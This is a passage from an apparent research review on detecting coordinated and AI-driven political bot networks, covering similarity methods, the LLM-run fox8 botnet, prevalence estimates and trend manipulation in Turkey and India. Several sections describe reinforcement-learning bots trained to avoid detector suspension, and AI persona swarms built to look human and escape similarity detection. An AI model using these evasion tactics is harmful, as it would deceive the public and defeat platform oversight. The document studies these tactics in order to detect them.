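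The method's main false positives are real people who openly act together, such as fans promoting a new album, activists on a day of protest and party members who all repost their candidate. Giving rare items more weight can make this problem worse. Hardly anyone outside a small local campaign reposts its announcements, so two of its volunteers may have a similarity close to 1. Silva and colleagues' correction doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for how active accounts are and how popular items are, but not for people with the same interests sharing the same things.

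Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for behaviour that has few innocent explanations, such as a group of accounts swapping usernames in rotation. They can also check whether a detector makes more mistakes with one political side, which would mean it has learned to detect people's politics. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of discussion on the messaging service Telegram, tests for this by setting each detector to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then counting how many ordinary channels of each political perspective it wrongly flags.

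Even a perfect measure of similarity between accounts could not show who controls them. A hundred accounts that repost the same minister might belong to one contractor, to paid staff, to a hundred admirers, or to something in between, like the Turkish retweet groups whose members agree to repost one another. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method cannot establish intent or authenticity. Researchers have concentrated on coordination partly because, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out, outsiders can measure it more easily than deception.

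Finding out who runs a network takes other kinds of evidence, such as login records, payments or the choice of targets. Linvill and Warren found 686 AI-driven accounts on X in 2024 but could not say who ran or paid for them. They inferred that the network was probably American because it backed particular candidates in Republican primaries, attacked Democrats in general elections and had no clear link to any foreign country, according to Reader Supported News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*.

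### What language models change

Accounts that all post the same sentence are easy to catch, but a language model can write a different version for each account. Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023) warned that this would weaken detectors that depend on wording.

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, though some of these accounts may well have belonged to people. Some of the accounts kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news. Yang and Menczer searched for those links and found 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. It promoted things like cryptocurrency scams, so it mostly interests researchers as an early example of an AI-powered botnet.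 *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes its accounts as normal-looking individually but very similar as a group.

Researchers first noticed fox8 because of a careless phrase, but they found the full network through the links its accounts shared. This suggests that similarity networks can still work when operators use language models, because rewriting a post doesn't change which website it promotes. Losing similar text as a clue may not matter much either. In Luceri and colleagues' data, which ended in 2020, before operators had ChatGPT, it was no better than guessing. It has been more useful elsewhere. In one collection of clusters in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), shared reposts and similar vocabulary were the only two of five clues that linked any accounts.

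Networks that only post replies, like the one Linvill and Warren studied, are harder to detect. An investigator could still compare whom the accounts replied to and when, but replies gave a weaker signal than any other kind of action in three of the four versions of Iannucci and colleagues' test. Researchers caught this network, like fox8, because its accounts posted a language model's refusals. Operators can filter out such mistakes, so the networks caught this way probably had careless operators.

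### People and software against adaptive bots

People who talk to these accounts may be able to catch them even if software can't do so reliably. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared people with software in a five-day experiment on DartPost, an imitation social network for research. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots and 225 belonged to Americans the researchers had recruited, though only 86 of these people took an active part.

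Each of four software agents ran 20 bots and promoted one position, such as a wealth tax or the safety of genetically modified food. The agents had learned by trial and error in a simulation that rewarded them for gaining followers and changing users' opinions, and penalized them when a bot detector suspended their accounts. Each day, the participants reported any accounts they thought were bots.

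The participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they got no better at spotting bots over the five days. Reports were more reliable when they agreed, as 63% of the accounts with two reports were bots, compared with 47% of those with one. Counting every report equally gave a precision of 0.58. When La Gatta and colleagues gave more weight to people who were good at spotting bots, precision was 0.67 and recall was 0.51. But they had identified those people using the same accounts, so this result somewhat overstates how well the method works.

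Detectors trained only on older datasets had lower precision than the weighted reports. One of them labeled every account a bot and had a precision of 0.51, so about half of the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. The share on DartPost as a whole was 26%, so all of these precision figures are higher than they would be across the platform.

The detectors improved greatly after training on some of the experiment's accounts. A weighted combination of them reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.68. Adding the participants' reports raised precision slightly, to 0.87, and didn't change recall. Most of the improvement came from training on bots from the same four campaigns. La Gatta and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can't do this when a new campaign begins.

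They recommend another way of combining people and software, which supposedly did better still, with an F1 of 0.80. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, which they report as 0.74 and 0.75, so the 0.80 must be a mistake.

None of these detectors looked for similarities among the 20 bots that each agent controlled. The experiment therefore shows that adaptive bots can get past people and single-account detectors, but it did not test whether they could avoid detection by a similarity network.

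### Judging accounts by their history

An account's opening date stays the same even if a language model rewrites its posts. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how well a detector can identify bots from such facts alone, using 2,432 manually labeled Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A detector that used only 24 facts about each account, including its age, follower numbers, profile completeness and username structure, reached an AUC of 0.977. A detector that used only text from the profile and one tweet reached 0.830, and combining both kinds of information gave 0.981.

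Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to contain about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's tweets do, to imitate what an operator with a language model might do. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and to 0.466 in a harsher version of the test. The edits could not affect the account-history detector, because it didn't use the tweets.

The high score may depend heavily on which accounts are in the dataset. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and about 1% of the bots, and the humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day. Many of them were evidently celebrities or organisations. Hays and colleagues found the same flaw in twibot-2020. It is much easier to tell a bot from a famous person than from someone who joined last month and has 30 followers. Katyal also notes that the approach will fail when operators use stolen accounts or accounts with years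 of history.

*MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) tested language models as bot detectors. It compared a single model that examined an account's profile, activity and recent tweets with a system in which several models each examined one kind of evidence and another model made the decision. The multi-model system caught 83% of the bots, against 60% for the single model. It classified about 70% of all accounts correctly, but labeling every account a bot would have done slightly better, since 72% of the test accounts were bots. The multi-model system also wrongly flagged more institutional accounts and more people who post about a single narrow subject, as many campaigners do.

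*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with 98.46% accuracy on a dataset containing the fox8 accounts and 97.5% on a set of simulated bots. But all the bots in the first dataset came from fox8, so the detector may have learned only that network's patterns.

### Swarms of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents more capable than any of these networks. The agents work together, imitate the way people behave in communities, and adapt as they go. The paper warns that such a swarm could manipulate beliefs across a whole population. Menczer, who helped develop similarity networks, is a co-author.

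Looking for similarities between accounts works because running many accounts has been laborious, so operators have reused names, links and schedules. If each persona has its own interests, friends and habits, much of that repetition could disappear. Iannucci and colleagues' calculations imply that below a certain level of similarity, no method can find a coordinated group from its public behaviour.

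However, a swarm can't avoid similarity entirely if it aims to make one message look popular, because many accounts have to push that message. They become easier to find as they concentrate on it. A swarm that spread its efforts widely enough to stay hidden would lose much of its power to push a particular post up the rankings. It could still try to persuade people in separate conversations, which similarity networks are poorly suited to detect.

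The AI-run networks that researchers have seen in use, including Linvill and Warren's and the Chinese operation that OpenAI reported, were much cruder and drew little attention. In Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), Linvill said anyone arguing about politics online was still probably talking to a real person. But these networks take little effort to run, and a researcher quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) thought one of them could easily be the work of a single person.

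These cases don't support the warning, but they are only weak evidence against it, because a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be less likely to get caught. Schroeder and colleagues write that the ultimate impact of swarms is "not predetermined".

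## How many accounts in political debate are automated?

Published estimates range from under 5% to 66%. They come from different years and tools, but much of the gap exists because some researchers counted accounts, while others counted tweets, links or replies.

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated the share of bots among active English-language Twitter accounts. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) gathered estimates from several political debates, including one by Ferrara and Bessi from the 2016 US presidential election. *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (Pacheco, 2023) followed Brazilian politics on Twitter through two elections.

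Academics have found it harder to count automated accounts since Twitter ended free data access. Several of the newest figures come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that looks for fake accounts. One, in IBTimes UK's *Over 18,000 Bot Accounts Allegedly Boosted Nicki Minaj's Pro-Trump Posts on X*, is about political posts by the rapper Nicki Minaj. Another, in WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), is about Georgia's race for governor.

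| Who | Period | Share of what | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | Three months from October 2015 | Active English-language accounts | Early Botometer, several versions | 9–15% |
| Bessi and Ferrara | 2016 | Accounts and tweets in the US election debate | Early Botometer | 14.4% of accounts, 18.45% of tweets |
| Pew Research Center | July–September 2017 | Tweeted links to popular websites | Botometer, cut-off 0.43 | 66% |
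| Pacheco | August 2018–March 2023 | Accounts tweeting about Brazilian politics each day | BotometerLite, cut-off 0.5 | Usually 15–20% |
| Twitter | 2022 | Daily users who could see adverts | Staff review of sampled accounts | Under 5% |
| Cyabra | November–December 2025 | Profiles that engaged with 51 of Minaj's posts | Cyabra's own classification | 34% |
| Cyabra | Autumn 2026 | Replies on X about Georgia's race for governor | Cyabra's own classification | Up to 25% |

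The estimates also cover different kinds of accounts. The academics and Pew looked for automated accounts, Twitter for false or spam accounts, and Cyabra for inauthentic accounts, which a person may run by hand.

### Accounts, tweets and links

Bots usually post more than people do, so their share of tweets is higher than their share of accounts. Bessi and Ferrara's figure of 18.45%, often quoted as 19% or a fifth, is a share of tweets. They put bots at 14.4% of accounts, which implies that the average bot tweeted about a third more than the average non-bot account. In a 2019 study of the US midterms by Luceri and others, suspected bots made up 21.1% of accounts and produced 30.6% of tweets.

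Pew's 66% is even further from a share of accounts, because it is a share of links, and some accounts post far more links than others. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news and current events sites, while the 500 most active humans posted about 6%. The 66% also isn't specific to politics. Suspected bots posted 41% of the links to political sites shared mainly by liberals and 44% of those to sites shared mainly by conservatives. Pew's figure therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of political accounts on Twitter were bots.

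Newer reports mix units in the same way. Cyabra's *Analyzing Fake Profiles' Impact on Romania's Election Crisis* reports that 16% of the accounts discussing the crisis on X were fake, and that fake accounts produced 34% of the engagement on one post by the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The second figure covers only that post, which was presumably picked because it looked suspicious.

Ferrara's survey combines the academic results to estimate that 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, plus or minus two points, engage in some kind of spam. That estimate is hard to justify because three of the four account figures come from heated political debates, which may attract more bots than Twitter as a whole, and a simple average of the four would be about 16%. The survey also lists 99.4% as the accuracy or confidence of the midterm study, but in the passage it quotes, that figure is the share of accounts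 without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended.

### Twitter's 5% and Musk's challenge

Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day through a website or app that can show adverts. Staff made the estimate by reviewing random samples of these accounts, using private data as well as public posts. In May 2022 Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company, said the real share could be 20% or much higher. He tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October before the case reached trial, so no court decided who was right.

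Outside studies couldn't have settled whether Twitter's 5% figure was right, because they measured the share of fakes among a different set of accounts. A bot that posts only through the API never opens the app, so Twitter didn't count it, however much it tweeted. Twitter did count people who only read tweets, whom Varol and colleagues excluded by requiring at least 200 tweets in total and 90 during the three months they studied. If 100 accounts log in, five are fake, and 30 post regularly, including all five fakes, then 17% of the regular posters are fake. Twitter's 5% and the academics' 15% could therefore both have been correct.

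The figures since Musk took over don't establish how many accounts are automated either. GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets* reports Cyabra's finding that inauthentic accounts drove 40% of the activity on two of his posts against Kamala Harris's 2024 ticket, but we can't infer much about other people's posts from two by the platform's owner. The 200,000 Chinese accounts that X announced in August 2026 would be less than 0.1% of a platform with several hundred million users. That share is a minimum, since it includes only one network that X happened to catch.

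### Same accounts, different answers

Even with the unit fixed, the method can change the answer. The two ends of Varol and colleagues' 9% to 15% range come from models trained on different data, so the range is not a margin of error. A model trained only on older spam bots, which researchers had caught with decoy accounts, gave 9%. One trained on accounts that volunteers had recently labelled by hand gave up to 15%, because it could recognise bots that behave more like humans. The true share could lie outside the range, and Varol and colleagues point out that very sophisticated bots may have fooled the volunteers too.

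*Bot, or not?* (Martini and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods of detecting bots on 122,884 Twitter accounts from political debates in five Western democracies. The methods were Botometer, a rival program called Tweetbotornot, and "heavy automation", which treats a very high posting rate as the sign of a bot. Each method found bots in all five debates, but they produced "very different results". Martini and colleagues argue that neither checking by hand nor combining the methods solves the basic problem. If two programs disagree about an account, a third check helps only if it's more reliable than they are.

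A 2022 benchmark by Alipur and others, reproduced in Ferrara's survey, shows how large such disagreements can be. The benchmark tested Botometer and Tweetbotornot on collections of known bots, with a cut-off of 0.5 for both. Both caught 99% of the self-declared bots from Botwiki. In a set of Italian retweeting bots, Botometer caught 80% and Tweetbotornot caught 2%. In a set of political bots, Botometer caught 100% and Tweetbotornot caught 31%. A researcher using Tweetbotornot could therefore find almost no bots in a debate where a researcher using Botometer would find thousands.

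In Brazil, Pacheco used BotometerLite to score 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts, and deliberately gave no single estimate of how many accounts were bots. The share of accounts scoring above 0.5 was usually between 15% and 20% a day, but it passed 50% on some days during the pandemic and after the 2022 election. These spikes may reflect real increases in bots, but BotometerLite judges accounts only by their profiles, so a rush of new accounts opened by excited voters might produce a similar spike.

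Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, studied 315 million of these tweets, from August 2018 to June 2022, using cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They give no overall share of bots either. The tone of the supposed bots' tweets was steadier than that of people's tweets at the two lower cut-offs, but had sharper spikes at 0.9. The cut-off therefore affected the bots' apparent tone as well as their number, so the paper's conclusion that bots kept a narrower emotional tone is rather weakly supported.

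### Correcting a raw count

A detector's flags include the bots it catches and the people it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the recall of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 10% from the earlier example, if 20.5% of accounts are flagged, 15% are actually automated, and if 11.4% are flagged, 2% are. The estimate depends more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. In the first case, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 1.2 points, while raising recall by one point lowers it by only 0.2 points.

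Botometer's error rates vary far more than that. Alipur and others measured them at a cut-off of 0.5 on four labelled collections. The next table applies each pair of rates to an imaginary debate in which Botometer flags 25% of accounts.

| Collection that supplied the error rates | Recall | False-alarm rate | True share if 25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts from Botometer users' feedback | 82% | 19% | 10% |
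| "Kaiser" (politicians and bots) | 87% | 25% | 0% |
| Italian retweeters | 80% | 35% | Below zero |
| Twibot-2020 | 30% | 22% | 38% |

A negative estimate means the borrowed error rates are wrong for that debate. Botometer was trained on all four collections, so it may perform worse on new accounts.

On the accounts they labelled, Varol and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 15% and a recall of 89%. With that false-alarm rate, their model would flag 15% of accounts even if none were bots, and 15% is the share it flagged in their upper estimate. Some accounts almost certainly were bots, because the false-alarm rate on Twitter was probably lower than in the test. The test used equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score range, which made ambiguous accounts much more common than on Twitter. Varol and colleagues also estimated that their first model was 86% accurate on Twitter's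 real mix of accounts, one percentage point better than calling every account human would be if 15% were bots.

To use the formula, researchers need to hand-check random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts from the debate they are studying. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 10% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 human accounts. Varol and colleagues' volunteers spent an average of 33 seconds on each account they judged human, so one person could check that many in about 32 hours.

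Labelling the accounts correctly is harder. When two of those volunteers checked the same account, they agreed only 75% of the time. If checkers tend to mistake convincing bots for people, the formula will give too low a figure however many accounts they examine. Error rates from an earlier debate are a poor substitute, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer's performance varied with language and its scores changed over time. Platforms may also suspend some of the accounts before anyone can check them.

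Researchers also can't use a detector's error rate for accounts to correct a share of tweets, links or replies. Varol and colleagues' software sometimes flagged unusually active people as bots. Each of those mistakes adds only one account to the bot count but may add hundreds of tweets, so Pew's 66% may be further off than the detector's error rate for accounts suggests.

Some researchers avoid estimating a share. In *Opinion Manipulation on Farsi Twitter*, Farzam, Moradi and colleagues (2022) accept that Botometer doesn't classify individual accounts accurately, so they compare average scores across 11 trending topics instead. Among the most retweeted accounts, averages were higher in divisive political discussions than in apolitical ones. This comparison works if Botometer makes similar mistakes in both kinds of discussion, but it may not, because people arguing about politics may tweet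 more like bots. Later suspensions and deactivations provide some independent support. Among the most retweeted tenth of accounts, the odds of either were almost twice as high in the divisive discussions, although some owners may have closed their accounts for fear of the authorities.

### One in four replies in Georgia

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterms, WSB-TV reported a claim by Cyabra about the race for governor of Georgia. Cyabra attributed "as many as 1 in 4" of the replies it examined on X to inauthentic accounts at certain times, including the week of the debate. This is a peak, so the average over the campaign could be much lower. The headline was about how often bots write the comments, but people can run inauthentic accounts too.

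A quarter of the replies in a debate can come from very few accounts. If 50 fake accounts post 50 replies each and 5,000 people post 7,500 between them, the fake accounts write a quarter of the replies but make up about 1% of the accounts.

WSB-TV's report of the claim did not include the number of replies examined, a list of accounts or an error rate. Cyabra said hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another and responding to the same conversations. That is better evidence than a score alone, but many real viewers also reply to the same posts within seconds during a televised debate. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates.

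One clue to the missing error rate is that Cyabra, according to IBTimes UK, puts inauthentic activity in ordinary social media discussion at 7% to 10%. If that is the share its software normally flags, the false-alarm rate in such discussion is unlikely to be much above 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a recall of 80%, a flagged share of 25% would mean a true share of about 21%, so the claim would be mostly right. But this estimate makes two unsafe assumptions. The first is that the software makes no more mistakes with people who argue under candidates' posts than with everyone else, and the second is that the people it wrongly flags reply no more often than others.

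The earlier figures don't establish a trend. Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6–9% in Georgia's Senate race and 1–3% nationally, but those figures covered tweets about the races, not replies at their peak. Cyabra's summaries of its 2026 work are inconsistent. *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* mentions coordinated inauthentic accounts in five of six competitive races, while a summary in *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* reports coordinated inauthentic activity in all six.

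Readers can at least check the arithmetic when a report includes the counts. In 2024, the Washington Examiner's *Number of accounts spreading false information about 2024 election explode on X* reported that Cyabra had found 15% of pro-Trump profiles and 7% of pro-Biden profiles to be fake. The article's own counts give 13% (12,391 of 94,363) and 8% (803 of 10,065).

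## Do bots make political messages more visible?

A bot's repost makes a message more visible only if real users pass the message on, the platform's software displays it more prominently, or a politician or journalist repeats it. The strongest evidence is about the platform's software, and most of it comes from Twitter's trending topics in the 2010s.

### Bots in the first seconds

For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017; published in 2018), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected every public tweet that linked to articles from 120 websites with a poor record for accuracy. The data ran from mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, which included the US presidential election, and covered 13.6 million tweets and 389,569 articles. The researchers selected websites rather than judging each article, but when they checked a sample of the articles, they could verify fewer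 than 15%.

They then looked for bots with Botometer, which their research group had built, using a cut-off of 0.5. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, Botometer flagged 6% as bots. These accounts posted 31% of the tweets, so the average suspected bot tweeted about seven times as much as the average other account. Among the 961 accounts that had shared the articles most often, Botometer flagged 33%.

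Suspected bots were also especially common among the accounts that shared a story in its first few seconds. Shao and colleagues think this early activity exposes many people to a story and makes it more likely to go viral. That's plausible, but an account that posts within seconds is likely to be automated whether or not the story later spreads. This part of the study covered only the 1,000 most viral stories, so it can't show whether the many stories that didn't spread widely had fewer bots at the start.

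People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted suspected bots as much as they retweeted other people. An article with twice as many bot tweets also tended to have more than twice as many human tweets. Articles from fact-checking websites showed no such pattern. Shao and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that bots trigger human sharing. But the influence could instead run the other way, because a bot that reposts whatever is popular will be most active on stories that people already like.

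Some bots tried to get influential users' attention by mentioning them. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about millions of illegal votes. Accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention users with more followers. This is good evidence that bots used the tactic, but it doesn't show that it worked.

To estimate how much the bots mattered, Shao and colleagues mapped who had retweeted whom before the election, a network of 630,368 accounts, and then removed accounts from it one at a time. Removing the most influential accounts, few of which were likely to be bots, had the largest effect. Removing suspected bots was the next best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation. It also reduced total retweets effectively, but only after they had removed more than 10% of all accounts.

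The researchers conclude that removing likely bots would eliminate most of the low-credibility content. This is true of the number of different articles, but that count treats an article with one retweet the same as one with 30,000 tweets. They also assume that if a bot had not posted an article, nobody else would have.

### Taking the bots out of the data

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) seem to disagree. In *The spread of true and false news online*, they found that false news spread further than true news on Twitter because people were more likely to share it, not because of bots.

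"The spread of true and false news online" studied about 126,000 "cascades" from 2006 to 2017, all concerning claims that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. A cascade is a tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. True claims rarely spread to more than 1,000 users, while the most successful 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000.

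Vosoughi and colleagues used a bot detector to remove suspected bots before this analysis. Their main conclusions didn't change when they put the bots back, when they removed every cascade a bot started, including the human retweets, or when they tried a second detector and different cut-offs. Bots accelerated true and false news by roughly the same amount.

Bots can help both true and false stories spread without explaining why false ones spread further. Suppose a false story would get 1,000 retweets without bots and a true story would get 500. If bots add a fifth to each, the totals rise to 1,200 and 600, and the false story is still twice as popular. Vosoughi and colleagues wanted to explain that gap, so bots didn't matter for their purposes, but their finding isn't evidence that bots make no difference.

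Removing a bot from a dataset also differs from removing it from Twitter. If a bot retweets a politician and one of the bot's followers then retweets the same post, the follower's retweet stays in the data after researchers remove the bot. Researchers can't easily trace the bot's influence, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original post, even when the user found that post through someone else's retweet.

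Shao and colleagues similarly object that Vosoughi and colleagues did not consider that bots can amplify an article by resharing links that people posted first. They also point out that Vosoughi and colleagues covered only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, whereas most of the articles in their own study had never been checked. This second objection is weaker because Vosoughi and colleagues also had students investigate a separate sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined, and found a nearly identical gap between true and false news.

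### Bots compared with verified accounts

Bots also have to compete with accounts that people already know. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied tweets about the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and the 2018 Yellow Vests protests in France. About 630,000 accounts took part in the first debate and 880,000 in the second. Their classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. Fewer than 1% were Twitter-verified accounts that behaved like bots, including news organisations, journalists and public figures.

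The verified accounts received far more retweets each than the other accounts, even after allowing for follower numbers, but there were so few of them that they attracted only a small fraction of all retweets. Unverified bots retweeted others more than chance would predict, but they received only slightly more retweets than people did.

These figures show how visible the bots' own posts were, but a bot designed to amplify someone else could succeed without ever being retweeted. González-Bailón and De Domenico partly addressed this by comparing how prominent news outlets were on Twitter with how many people visited their websites. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more people retweeting them, and bots made up no larger a share of the total. Bots therefore seem unlikely to have lifted obscure outlets above well-known ones, although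 some of the people retweeting may have found the posts through bots. González-Bailón and De Domenico did not test whether bots could manipulate hashtags or ranked feeds, where they think bots may be more successful.

The findings of all three studies are compatible. Bots may have given dubious articles an early push in 2016, sped up the spread of true and false stories alike, and still received far fewer retweets per account than newspapers and politicians.

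All three also rely on detectors that make many mistakes, but the mistakes affect them differently. In Shao and colleagues' random sample, false alarms alone could account for the 6% of accounts flagged as bots, so many of these may have been people who tweeted obsessively. They did check that Botometer wasn't just giving busy accounts higher scores. Even if Botometer was wrong about most of the flagged accounts, this small group still produced nearly a third of the tweets. Suspending bots would then stop fewer of those tweets.

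Mistaking some real people for bots is less of a problem for Vosoughi and colleagues' analysis, since removing them is unlikely to favour either true or false news. Missed bots are a bigger problem because the analysis counts them as people. A second detector helps only if it catches bots that the first one missed.

González-Bailón and De Domenico's estimate of four in ten is well above most others, so their bot category probably contains many people. That would make bots look more like everyone else. For example, if people received an average of 10 retweets and bots received 20, but only a quarter of the flagged accounts were really bots, the flagged group would average 12.5, and bots would appear only slightly more successful than people.

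### Fake trends in Turkey

The evidence is much clearer for Twitter's list of trending topics. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019; revised in 2021), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues investigated trends in Turkey that had no obvious source. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and these attacks were ephemeral because the evidence disappeared within minutes.

In a typical attack, a large group of accounts tweeted the same phrase at nearly the same time, padded with random dictionary words. One tweet translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trends every five minutes by counting recent tweets without checking whether they still existed. Anyone who clicked on the new trend would see no sign of how it had started.

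Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose login details the attackers had obtained. Elmas and colleagues confirmed this by signing up their own account for a free-follower scheme that collected passwords. Over the next six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets, many promoting phrases that were about to trend.

Elmas and colleagues looked for the bursts of nonsense and the rapid deletions, so they didn't need to decide whether each account was a bot. Hardly anything else on Twitter looked like this, and in testing their classifier had no false positives and missed about 1% of the attacked trends. Between June 2015 and September 2019, it found 32,895 attacked trends, counting a phrase again if it trended on another day, and 108,682 accounts that took part. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, a 2023 follow-up, reports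 that attackers used the same accounts repeatedly.

The attacked phrases made up only 6.6% of Turkey's top 50 trends over the whole period, but the attackers concentrated on the top of the list. In the summer of 2019, attacked phrases made up an average of 47.5% of the top five each day. That share peaked at 68.4% four days before the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election. Turkish attacks also produced about a fifth of the top ten trends worldwide. Some of these phrases were not political, because agencies also sold the service to advertisers.

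It is usually hard to prove that bots caused a message to spread, because people were spreading it too, but in these attacks there was often nobody else. Elmas and colleagues had exact times for 1,650 attacked trends. In 71% of them, the attackers had already deleted all of their tweets when the phrase reached the list of trends. In about 91%, deleted tweets made up at least half of all tweets about the phrase before it trended, and they conclude that the attacks created these trends from scratch. The attackers seemed to be boosting an existing trend in only about 4% of cases.

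Phrases promoted in the attacks typically reached the trends list about five minutes after the tweets promoting them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed there for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top ten. Elmas and colleagues estimate that about 95% of attacks succeeded, but this may be too high because they could detect a failed attack only if it involved many tweets.

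Reaching the trending list didn't guarantee that other users would respond. Only the attacking accounts tweeted a hashtag advertising a café in the city of Samsun. But after an attack promoted a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, a candidate in the Istanbul election, popular users adopted it and drew in the wider public. Another attack promoted a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which set off a national controversy. In the last two cases, fake activity seems to have led to real discussion, although both subjects were already contentious and people might have argued about them that day anyway.

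Elmas and colleagues reported the problem to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021. The researchers looked for similar attacks in other countries and found no reliable examples, so the Turkish figures are weak evidence of how common fake trends were elsewhere.

### Volunteers on a schedule in India

Organisers can also create a trend with real supporters. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 WhatsApp groups supporting the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Around the 2019 general election, they found messages in these groups for 75 campaigns. Each message named a hashtag and a time, and linked to a document of prewritten tweets for members to post.

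One campaign asked supporters to tweet #ModiMeinHaiDum, which praises Modi's strength, at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019. By 9:05, 68 accounts had posted almost 500 tweets that the campaign had written in advance. By 9:30, the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was on India's nationwide trending list, where it stayed for eight hours. It had 46,000 tweets by the end of the day, though only 416 accounts had posted the prewritten ones.

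Of the 75 campaigns, 69 reached the national trends list, though on average only 141 participants copied tweets from the documents. Jakesch and colleagues estimate from the amount of repeated text in other hashtags that there were between 624 and 1,131 such campaigns in all.

Most of the participants were probably not bots. They usually joined only one or two campaigns, and Jakesch and colleagues found no evidence that they were paid. Of the 50 most regular participants, 16 described themselves as members of the BJP's social media team, and six were official accounts of prominent BJP politicians. Someone who saw the trend would not have known that it had been organised.

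The evidence that the campaigns caused the trends is weaker than in Turkey. Many tweets came from people who hadn't used the documents, and a hashtag praising a popular prime minister might have trended without help. But when thousands of tweets arrive at the scheduled time, the campaign is by far the most likely explanation.

Other media, including The Hindu and HuffPost India, picked up 32 of the campaigns. It is unclear whether the trends caused this coverage, because some campaigns concerned a politician's visit or a dispute over a defence contract, which journalists would probably have covered anyway.

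### Ranking that works against bots

Bots can also make a message less visible by burying it under other posts. After Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011, an unknown attacker used 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets that disrupted political conversations on Twitter. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (Thomas, Grier and Paxson, 2012) found that Twitter's search results contained 53% fewer bot tweets when sorted by relevance than when sorted newest first.

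How much visibility bots gain therefore depends on what the platform counts. A chronological list favors whoever posts most often, and the Turkish trends list favored a sudden burst of posts, even if those posts had since been deleted. A system that also takes into account how other users respond to a post, or how trustworthy the account looks, is harder to flood, but operators can buy fake likes and followers too. The 53% figure describes search results in 2011 and can't be applied to current X or TikTok feeds.

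### Views without an audience

Bots can inflate the numbers used to measure visibility. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to raise the view counts of fabricated videos on X before the US midterms. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of AI-generated clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appear to attack Democrats. Scores of other clips made false allegations about Democratic candidates.

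A month earlier, Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, had identified 16 of the celebrity videos, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). The videos carried CNN's logo and came from a network known as Matryoshka.

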